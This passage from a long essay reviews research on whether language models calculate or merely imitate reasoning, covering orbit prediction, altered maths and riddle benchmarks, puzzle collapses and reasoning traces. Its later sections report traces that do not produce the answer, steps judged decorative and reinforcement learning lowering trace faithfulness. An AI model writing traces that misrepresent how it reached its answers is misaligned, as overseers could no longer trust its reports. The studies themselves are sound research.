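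An observer who keeps these beliefs up to date can predict as well as possible. For the sticky coin, only two beliefs arise, one for each state of the minimal predictor. But Riechers and Crutchfield point out that even a source with finitely many states typically gives rise to infinitely many beliefs, so a predictor may need far more states than the source it predicts.

Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such beliefs in small transformers. They trained the networks to predict the output of simple sources with hidden states and calculated what an ideal observer would believe at each point. They could then recover these beliefs from the networks' internal activity with a linear formula. For one source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the same fractal appeared in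 the network's activity. The activity also carried information about tokens beyond the next one. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) later found evidence that the networks update beliefs in a parallel and only partly exact way that suits their architecture.

These experiments are good evidence for Sutskever's view, since the networks received only symbols and learned to track the state of the source. But tracking a source's state is different from recovering its mechanism. Löhr's machine and the smaller two-state generator produce exactly the same tosses, so no one could tell from the output, however long, which of them produced it. The sources in the experiments were also much simpler than a mathematician at work.

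### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose a source with a famous mechanism. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The two masses are m₁ and m₂, the distance between them is *r*, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that had learned to predict positions, as Kepler's laws do, would also learn Newton's law of gravitation.

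Researchers simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and turned each into a sequence of positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict what came next. Its predictions were almost perfect on solar systems it had never seen, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Next they trained it a little further to output forces, using the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its force predictions at the other points were poor. In a larger test, they took five samples of simulated solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described the model's forces in each. The program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found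 Newton's law in every sample.

The question about forces may have been a little unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which hardly affects its orbit, so even a model that had extracted all the information in the positions would lack the mass it needed to calculate the force. But the model also did badly on a broader test, in which Vafa and colleagues trained it on a hundred small artificial tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. It often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for very similar ones. They concluded that it relied on separate rules of thumb that didn't carry over to new tasks.

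In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. To an untrained network, neighbouring intervals are as unrelated as distant ones, and this network never fully learned how the intervals are arranged in space. When Liu and colleagues extracted the positions from the network, a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents positions this poorly has little chance of learning a law that depends on distance.

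Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training, because otherwise small errors built up until planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. A network given 100 past positions still didn't learn Newton's law. Its internal activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). A network given only two positions encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

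Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where gravity gives it an acceleration of 1 towards the sun, with a time step of 0.2. If it was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), the formula puts it next at (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. But two points are too few to fit an ellipse reliably without using gravity, so the short view forced the network towards forces.

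The network with the longer view predicted more accurately because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. But it was further from the mechanism that had produced the orbits, which is a problem for Sutskever's claim that better prediction brings a more faithful representation of the process behind the data. Fitting an ellipse and continuing along it is still a procedure that gives the right positions for every orbit of this kind, so the result doesn't necessarily mean the network was only copying the look of orbits. Liu and colleagues suspect that this procedure would fail in unfamiliar conditions where Newton's law would still work, but they didn't test this.

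Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and the networks' top choice for the next move was legal about 90% of the time. When they trained a network further to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, yet the faulty board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Two such boards can lead to different games later, so an ideal predictor of the whole game would distinguish them. The networks had apparently kept little more than they needed for the next move. The transformers that Shai and colleagues studied did better, but they had to track only a few hidden states, whereas Othello has an enormous number of possible boards.

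### The search that nobody writes down

Mathematical text presents a further difficulty because it omits most of the thinking that produced it. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen observes that mathematicians rarely describe how they think. George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard are exceptions. A published proof leaves out the failed ideas and the hunches that its author dropped after a few seconds. Benson-Tilsen concludes that training a model on such text doesn't train it in discovery.

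Demski agreed that a person's writing reveals little about how their mind works. But he still expected models to pick up some of the relevant habits of thought, and noted that training on checked answers can reinforce a way of searching that nobody has written down.

Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen both start from the fact that people spend hours or days on a piece of text, while a model has to predict each token with a fixed number of layers. Yudkowsky thinks this shows how much ability the training task requires, while Benson-Tilsen takes it as a reason to doubt that models will acquire that ability. Both can be right, because a task can require an ability that is hard to learn from its training data.

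Someone who factors 8,051 by trying each prime in turn will fail 22 times before reaching 83, but the written solution may show only 8,051 = 83 × 97. A model that has to produce the 83 immediately must either fit the whole search into one pass through its layers or have memorized the answer. For a much larger number it can do neither. At best, it can spread its probability over numbers that look like plausible factors, which are odd, about the right length, and don't end in 5. Next-token training rewards this too, because a plausible guess gives a lower loss than a wild one. So when the model can't do the calculation, training that would otherwise favour a procedure favours text that merely looks right.

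### What survives of the argument

On new problems with exact answers, the best predictor is one that calculates, so a model that only predicts the next token may still be calculating. But on the predictive account, real models fall short of ideal prediction because they follow what is typical in their training data, and an argument about ideal predictors can't rule that out. A low average error also doesn't show that a model calculates in a particular case, since the orbit model had no usable law of gravity even though its error was tiny.

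Training on next-token prediction favours learning a procedure for solving a type of problem when the problem comes up often enough to affect the average penalty, shortcuts fail, and the calculation fits into the steps the model has available. Writing out intermediate steps helps with the last condition. For example, a model is much more likely to find the factors of 8,051, which are 83 and 97, if it can first write out its failed attempts to divide by the 22 smaller primes.

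## What answers to altered problems can show

The training task doesn't settle whether a model calculates, so researchers have to test the model. One way is to make a familiar problem less typical while keeping it solvable by the same procedure. If the model is predicting what reasoning looks like, its accuracy should then fall. But such tests can prove only a limited amount, however many a model passes.

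### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added a number of 57 or more. You now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. Kripke imagined a sceptic who replies that by "plus" you may have meant a different operation all along, called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have done fits quus as well as addition, so your past answers give no reason to prefer 125 to 5. More practice doesn't help, because even after tests on numbers of up to twenty digits, the answers still fit a version of quus that differs from addition starting at twenty-one digits.

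Barman and colleagues apply this to language models. The training text plays the part of your past sums, and a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems, only adds a few more cases. They consider several replies:

- A trained network has dispositions, which cover sums that nobody has given it yet. They answer that we would still need to know whether it has a disposition to add or to "quadd".
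- Transformers can in principle run any computer program. This doesn't show that they learn to follow rules.
- A learner can assume that a rule holds until a counterexample turns up, and will then change its mind at most once. They object that this takes for granted that the words in the rule keep their meaning as the cases multiply.
- Kripke's own answer was that a use of a word is correct if it survives correction by a community of speakers. They point out that a model under test faces only a frozen record of past judgments.

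The reply about dispositions is stronger for language models than it was against Kripke, who asked what a person means by a word. A network's parameters determine what it would output for any given sum, whether or not anyone tries it, and researchers can look inside for anything that would make it switch rules when the numbers reach a certain size. The sceptic's argument also applies to people. Nobody has tested an accountant on every possible sum, yet we are confident that accountants can add. So test results can't prove that a model follows a rule, but they can make one account much more likely than the other.

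### Sums longer than the training examples

Quus is less far-fetched for a language model than it sounds, because the longest sums in the model's training data form a natural boundary. Barman and colleagues gave several small open models extra training on 50,000 additions, with numbers up to a set length, and then tested them on longer ones. Llama-3.2-1B trained on numbers of up to 15 digits and got 94% of sums within that length right. It got 0.1% right when the numbers were one or two digits longer, and none with three or four extra digits. Lucie-7B, which trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, fell from 99% to 14% with one or two extra digits and to 2% with three or four.

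We would expect such a cliff on the predictive account, whereas column addition works the same way at any length. But a model might also fail on longer numbers because it loses track of which digits share a column. When the researchers marked each digit's column for another model, Qwen3-0.6B, its accuracy three or four digits beyond the trained length rose from zero to 34%. The marks contain no information about carrying, so part of the original failure must have come from misaligning the digits. Barman and colleagues accept that longer sums test both reading long numbers and adding them.

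They also gave ten open models, with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters, 214 pairs of word problems. In one pair, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the general formula, (a − b − c) × d. It then had to apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 and 53 of them for tests and calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each:

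(347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485

Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did almost equally well when solving the second problem directly, with 92% and 90% correct. When they had to use their own formulas, Qwen3-32B got 87% and Qwen3-8B got 72%, a difference that had not shown up in their scores on ordinary problems.

With quantities of up to 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell to 43.5%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59% to 2%. Qwen3-32B still wrote 191 correct formulas, but it got the right answer from only 90 of them with the huge numbers, compared with 181 with ordinary ones. The researchers had switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning traces and capped the length of answers, which makes long multiplication harder. The result therefore shows a weakness in arithmetic under tight limits more than an inability to see what problems have in common.

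In a further experiment, the models received a rule for adding one column at a time and had to record the state after every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of these came with a correct record. For 55,900 + 40,560, it recorded a 0 for every digit of the result and ended in a state that would give 100,000. It then gave the correct answer, 96,460. The procedure it wrote down did not produce that answer, and a test that scored only answers would have missed this.

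### New names and numbers

School word problems are easy to alter without changing the steps they need. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from the popular benchmark GSM8K into templates and filled each with 50 sets of new names and numbers. If models work out the answers, they should score about as well on the new versions as on the originals, but if they rely on having seen the originals or very similar problems, their scores should drop.

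Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, much like saying that a few of Janet's eggs were rather small. These clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. But the accuracy of GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested, fell almost not at all when only names and numbers changed.

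A reanalysis has since weakened the result for names and numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also generally contained larger numbers, and once the researchers allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight. One model, phi-2, had no significant drop when it wrote a short program and left the arithmetic to a computer, so its trouble was probably with calculation. For two others, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

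With only 100 original problems, a small drop is hard to detect, so the other twelve models' scores may also have fallen. Długosz and colleagues didn't retest problems with irrelevant clauses, where the drops had been largest. But they did show that a lower score on altered problems can have several causes, only some of which support the predictive account.

All of those models are now old. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports tests of models on several altered versions of the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did drastically worse when the problems contained distracting material. The stronger models mostly handled new wording and formats.

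Harder problems still reveal differences. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) covers 13 alterations of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. All the models handled changes of wording fairly well. The open models did much worse when the alteration scrambled the syntax or encoded the text visually, and some scored zero. Such changes make a problem hard to read, so a model could fail on a problem it would solve if it recovered the text. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of olympiad-style problems on which frontier models lose accuracy after changes that don't affect the answer. Some of the changes exploit unstated assumptions that an expert would notice. Because these examples were chosen, they can show that weak spots exist,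 but not how common they are.

### New rules

A model might have seen so many sums that one with new numbers is still familiar. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, therefore kept the kind of task but changed its rules. In one test, models had to add in base 9, where you carry at 9 instead of 10. For 68 + 57, the units give 8 + 7 = 15, which is one nine and six, so you write 6 and carry 1. The next column gives 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, which is one nine and three, so the answer is 136. The method is the same as in ordinary addition, but text that starts with 68 + 57 almost never continues with 136.

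Wu and colleagues built 11 tasks that changed the usual rules. In one, the knights and bishops in chess swapped starting places, and the model had to judge whether an opening was legal. To check that a model understood the new rule, they also asked simpler questions, such as which number follows another in base 9. GPT-4 and the other models of the time did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the usual versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on methods that worked only under the usual rules.

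Lower accuracy in base 9 doesn't show that a model isn't actually adding in base 10. Someone who adds in columns remembers that 8 and 7 make 15, and has to convert each fact like this before using it in base 9. Most people would slow down and make mistakes, even though they do add in base 10. The test shows how widely a procedure applies. Scores above chance in base 9 are also hard to explain by typical text alone, since the typical continuation is the base-10 answer.

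### Riddles without the trick

Riddles are a harsher test, because the typical answer to the familiar version is wrong for the altered one. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. The solution is that Sunday is his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed the second "Sunday" to "Monday", so the answer is simply that he left the next day. They made 30 pairs of original and altered riddles and gave each item ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also tested 100 people, who answered six items each.

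| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models, correct | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People, correct | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models, looked for a trick | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People, looked for a trick | 63.3% | 11.6% |

In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models gave an inventive answer where a literal one would do. People more often made the opposite mistake and took real riddles literally.

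Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorized the riddles by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. A model that had memorized a riddle was more likely to solve it, but less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence for what Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, since a stored answer should help with the original riddle and interfere with the altered one.

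However, all nine models answered without a reasoning trace, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so they had little room to notice that a familiar riddle had changed. Many of the altered items also still end by asking how this is possible, which suggests a catch to anyone who knows riddles, but people did much better with the same wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did well, with 91% correct over both kinds. The study shows that most leading models often respond to a riddle's resemblance to a known one when they answer at once. It doesn't show how the same models add numbers or how they do on riddles after a long trace.

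### Unlikely correct answers

In some tasks, researchers can change the probability of the correct answer while keeping the rule the same. In the cipher rot-13, every letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, so "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding takes the same steps whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an odd string of words. On the predictive account, though, a model should do better when the decoded message is likely text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy and colleagues, explains weaknesses of early models as traces of their training to predict the next word. Wu and colleagues mention earlier research that found something similar in arithmetic, where models did better with numbers that were common in their training data.

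A model could be following a procedure even if its accuracy depends on how probable the answer is. A person reading a smudged note uses the visible shapes but also guesses which words make sense, and will make more mistakes if the message is strange. A model that decodes each letter with some uncertainty might likewise combine what it decodes with a guess about which words are likely. McCoy and colleagues themselves found it remarkable that a next-word predictor could do rot-13 at all. To separate the two accounts, a researcher would need to test whether the model can decode messages that are almost impossible to guess.

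### Ten disks and 1,023 moves

The best-known dispute about altered problems concerns longer problems. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. All the other disks must move to the spare peg before the largest can move, and then move again to go on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.

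Suppose a system follows the right procedure but makes a slip in one move out of a thousand, and never corrects it. Its chance of a perfect solution is 0.999 multiplied by itself once for each move:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The system is the same at twelve disks as at five, even though a graph of these figures looks like a collapse. Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, so at any constant error rate per move, accuracy that starts at 90% falls to about 3% when five disks are added. A steep fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a system isn't following a procedure. Stronger evidence would be an error rate per move that rises as the puzzle gets bigger, even for the first few moves.

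Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported a change of that kind in *The Illusion of Thinking*, the Apple paper that Bubeck later dismissed. They tested reasoning models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost every five-disk tower, which fits an accuracy of about 99.9% per move. At that rate, half of its attempts at ten or twelve disks should have gone almost 700 moves without an error. But the first error came at around move 100 with ten disks, and before move 50 with twelve.

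Other results supported the same conclusion. As the puzzles got harder, the models wrote longer traces, but close to the point of collapse the traces got shorter, even though the models were well below their length limit. Giving the models the full algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. In a puzzle about actors and their agents crossing a river, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves of an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. This explanation fits the predictive account, but they couldn't check it without access to the training data.

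### The objections to Apple's test

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the collapse came from the design of the tests. Three of the objections matter here:

- **Length of output.** At about ten tokens per move, a complete solution for more than 12 or 13 disks would not fit into the 64,000 tokens available. Some models also broke off with a remark that they wanted to avoid making the answer too long.
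- **Impossible puzzles.** With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the river puzzle has no solution, yet models got a zero for not solving it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism.
- **Typing out moves.** When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well.

In response, Apple's researchers removed tower puzzles with more than 12 disks and river puzzles with six or more pairs from their paper. The collapse remained because it started at seven or eight disks and three pairs. The token limit doesn't explain it, as Lawsen also recognized, since a ten-disk solution takes only about 10,000 tokens. The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, in case random sampling was causing the errors. It failed at eight disks, whereas with random sampling it solved 18% of the eight-disk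 puzzles.

The objection about programs isn't decisive, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model could write the program from memory. Lawsen also ran too few trials for firm statistics. The early errors don't prove Apple's case either. Lawsen noted that with large towers, models tended to skip the intermediate states and just list the moves. A person who knew the method would also make mistakes much sooner if they did this.

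### Following a known plan for longer

Apple's puzzles combine two tasks, finding a plan and carrying it out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested only the second. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it can keep going for

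H = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

steps before its chance of a perfect record drops to one half. At 99% per step this gives 69 steps, and at 99.9% it gives 693. A small gain in accuracy can thus make a great difference to the length of task a model can finish.

Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Their error rate also rose as the turns went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more mistakes there were in the record, the more often the models went wrong at turn 100. Larger models were no better in this respect. The predictive account leads us to expect this result. A system that only did the addition would start from the wrong total but add the next number correctly.

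Qwen3 models that wrote a reasoning trace didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern, or that the models may have ignored their earlier answers, which their traces did not refer back to.

Traces also let models do far longer calculations in a single reply. The researchers measured the longest sum each model got right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which answered at once, could add only a handful of numbers, while its reasoning version R1 managed over 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 steps and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 steps. The words and numbers were combined at random, so the totals could not have come from a memorized page. This is strong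 evidence that GPT-5 carried out some procedure for adding long lists, though it may not have added the numbers in order.

### Newer models on the old puzzles

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem that Apple described, and that it would be interesting to revisit the results, but he gave no data. In the same essay, Kambhampati thought that Apple had found the limit of how many steps a model's training prepares it to follow, and that newer models had only extended it. A model that now solves twelve disks might have learned the procedure or trained on longer examples, so a better score on the same puzzle wouldn't settle the question. The position of the first error in puzzles much larger than any likely training example would be better evidence.

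*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Apple's approach to nine puzzles and tests models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. It attributes sharp collapses in performance to a limit on how much of the puzzle's state a model can track. It doesn't test the models Bubeck had in mind.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) provides evidence that Gemini 3 Pro follows a procedure on another of Apple's puzzles, rearranging stacks of blocks. In its traces, the model lists the blocks on top of each one it needs, then deals with them in turn. The traces get longer in proportion to the length of the plan, whereas those of the models Apple tested shrank as the puzzles became too hard. Gemini 3 Pro also stayed accurate when the researchers disguised the puzzle so that it no longer looked like block stacking, which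 is difficult to explain if it relied on typical solutions. The evidence for the step-by-step method is less secure than the evidence from the disguise because it comes from the text and length of the traces, and a model's written steps may not produce its answer. Qwen3-32B, for example, wrote out tidy steps for 55,900 + 40,560, but its correct answer did not come from them.

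## Whether the written steps do the computing

Even when a model's written steps don't produce its answer, writing them may still help. A reasoning trace can play three roles:

- As a *workspace*, it holds results that later steps use. A model uses its trace this way if it writes "carry 1" and reads the 1 back when it adds the tens.
- As *extra computing time*, it lets the network do more work before the answer is due. The work happens in the network's internal activity, and the words could be anything.
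- As a *display*, it follows an answer that the network has already reached. The model would have given the same answer without it.

Researchers can tell these roles apart by interfering with the trace:

| Role | Change a written result | Put dots in place of the words | Make the model answer early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Answer changes to match | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Extra computing time | Answer stays the same | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
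| Display | Answer stays the same | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |

If the written steps serve as a workspace, that fits the generative account, as long as the answer changes as the procedure prescribes. The words can also matter on the predictive account, but only as a cue that makes some answers more typical than others, like the mumbling in Kambhampati's comparison. If the steps provide extra computing time, that suggests the network is calculating something internally, since a row of dots doesn't make any particular answer more typical. If the steps are a display, that fits both accounts, because the model may have remembered the answer or calculated it before writing anything.

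### Why writing can help

Information in a transformer moves up through a fixed number of layers. At each layer, a token's position can read from earlier positions, but only what the layer below produced there. A longer input adds more positions to this computation but no more layers. When the model writes a token, that token becomes input to the first layer, so a result from the top layer can be used in another full pass.

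Suppose five cups stand in a row, someone rearranges them many times, and the task is to give the final order. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies a mathematical version of this task with 60 possible rearrangements, where a blind guess is right one time in 60. A network can save time by combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 7 rounds for a list of 128 rearrangements. But the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, while the network's number of layers is fixed. A model that writes down the current order after each rearrangement has only a short calculation to do each time.

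Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much writing adds. They compared transformers with Turing machines, which are idealized computers that read and write one symbol at a time on a tape. For an input of *n* tokens and a trace of *t* tokens, and leaving out logarithmic factors, they proved that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

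TIME(t) is the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps, and CoT(t) is the set that transformers can solve after writing about *t* tokens. Every problem in TIME(t) is also in CoT(t), because a transformer can record one step of the machine in each token and look back through these records for what the machine last wrote at its current place on the tape. There is also a limit to what writing can achieve, since a Turing machine could do the same work as the transformer in about t² + n² steps, where *n* is the length of the input.

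The problems a transformer can solve depend heavily on the length of its trace. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem that becomes solvable with a trace that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A trace proportional to the input's length is enough for the cups and for any other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory. If the trace can be as long as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, the usual definition of solving a problem efficiently.

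The proof that writing helps assumes an idealized transformer. Its attention heads, which read from other positions, each divide their attention equally among the positions they select. A position can't attend to itself, the network can rescale chosen parts of its activity separately, and its numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. The claim that transformers can't do the same tasks without writing relies on standard conjectures in complexity theory. Most importantly, the theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them.

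Some procedures that people write out don't require writing. Column addition is one, even though a carry can run through every column. A carry reaches a column exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on, and a network can check this for all columns at once. So the theorem doesn't imply that a model has to write down its carries.

A proof by He and colleagues applies to every transformer, however developers trained it. If someone replaces a finished trace with text that doesn't depend on the trace's contents, such as filler or a repetition of the question, the model's accuracy can't exceed the best that any computation of fixed depth can achieve on that task. For long lists of cup rearrangements, that limit is no better than guessing. In their experiments, small transformers that wrote down each intermediate result solved lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements,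 but their accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the researchers erased the trace. Transformers trained without a trace solved only short lists, though those with more layers solved longer ones.

### Dots in place of words

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found a task on which networks do as well when they produce dots as when they write out reasoning steps. The network receives a list of numbers and has to say whether three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit place. For example, 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. They trained networks with 34 million parameters on ten million lists. On lists of twelve three-digit numbers, a network that had to answer immediately got 66% right, close to chance, while one that first produced a row of dots got 100%.

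Dots help here because the task splits into parts that don't depend on each other. The network can add a different pair of numbers at each dot, then check in a later layer whether a third number completes any of the pairs. To test whether the dots held useful results, Pfau and colleagues froze most of a trained network and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of them. There are 10³⁶ possible lists of twelve three-digit numbers, so the network can't have stored the answers. This is strong evidence that a network can carry out a procedure whose steps don't appear in the text.

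The network needed special training to do this. Half of its training examples contained written sums of pairs instead of dots, which showed it how to split up the task. When Pfau and colleagues trained a network on dots alone, its accuracy stayed at about 71% on lists of fourteen numbers, no higher than when it answered at once. Written examples in which each step depended on earlier ones didn't help either, although most human reasoning has that form. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, which had no such training, did no better with filler on ordinary questions and mathematics problems.

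Dots also don't let the network do more steps in sequence, because it can't use them to pass a result from its top layer back to the bottom. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) examines the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. An idealized transformer whose attention heads each look at a single position can solve this with a written trace about as long as the string, but with dots alone it needs a number that grows faster than any fixed power of that length.

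### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Kambhampati's group (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a trace has to be about the problem. They trained networks with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell it could explore next, A\* adds the steps taken so far to an estimate of the steps remaining, then explores the cell with the lowest total. A cell 12 steps from the start, and 5 columns and 3 rows from the goal, has a total of 12 + 5 + 3 = 20. Because the rules are exact, a program can check every line of a trace.

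One network trained on 500,000 mazes with their correct traces and paths. Another trained on the same mazes and paths, but each maze came with the trace of a different maze. A third trained on only the mazes and paths.

| Training | Correct paths, same type of maze | Correct paths, open caves |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% |

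The network trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given, so it can't have been using the trace as a record of its search. Yet it found slightly more paths than the network trained on correct traces. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy dipped, then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. They concluded that it matters more for the traces to be consistent than meaningful. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, uses these results to argue against treating traces as a record of thought.

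Training on correct traces didn't guarantee that a network learned the algorithm either. In another experiment, a network trained on correct traces solved 68% of new mazes that needed searches of a familiar length, but only 16% of those that needed the longest searches. When it found a correct path through one of the latter, the path followed a valid trace just over half the time. For a network trained on a different type of maze, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct paths from 56% to 89% but lowered the share of those paths with a valid trace from 81% to 43%. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning probably doesn't give models an incentive to write faithful traces.

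The swapped traces must have helped, since the network trained only on paths solved just 10% of the mazes. They probably helped by giving the network more computing time, although learning to write long traces may also have changed how it trained. The network trained on swapped traces still had to find the path from the maze itself, and it could build on the cells of the path it had already written. So the experiment shows that mazes of this size don't require a meaningful search trace, but not that these networks merely predicted typical paths. An irrelevant trace wouldn't help with a long list of cup rearrangements if the model had to give the final order immediately after the trace.

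### Steps that make little difference

In ordinary language models, researchers can alter the steps of a finished trace one at a time. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer straight after it, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes:

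score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.70 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.26 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.20 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.12. The second measurement is meant to detect steps that could support the answer by themselves but seem unnecessary because earlier steps contain the same information.

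On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Altering these steps changed the probability by at most half a percentage point on average. Most of them were intermediate calculations, and in some the model appeared to check its work. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of a trace and had the model answer from the rest, accuracy fell only slightly, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

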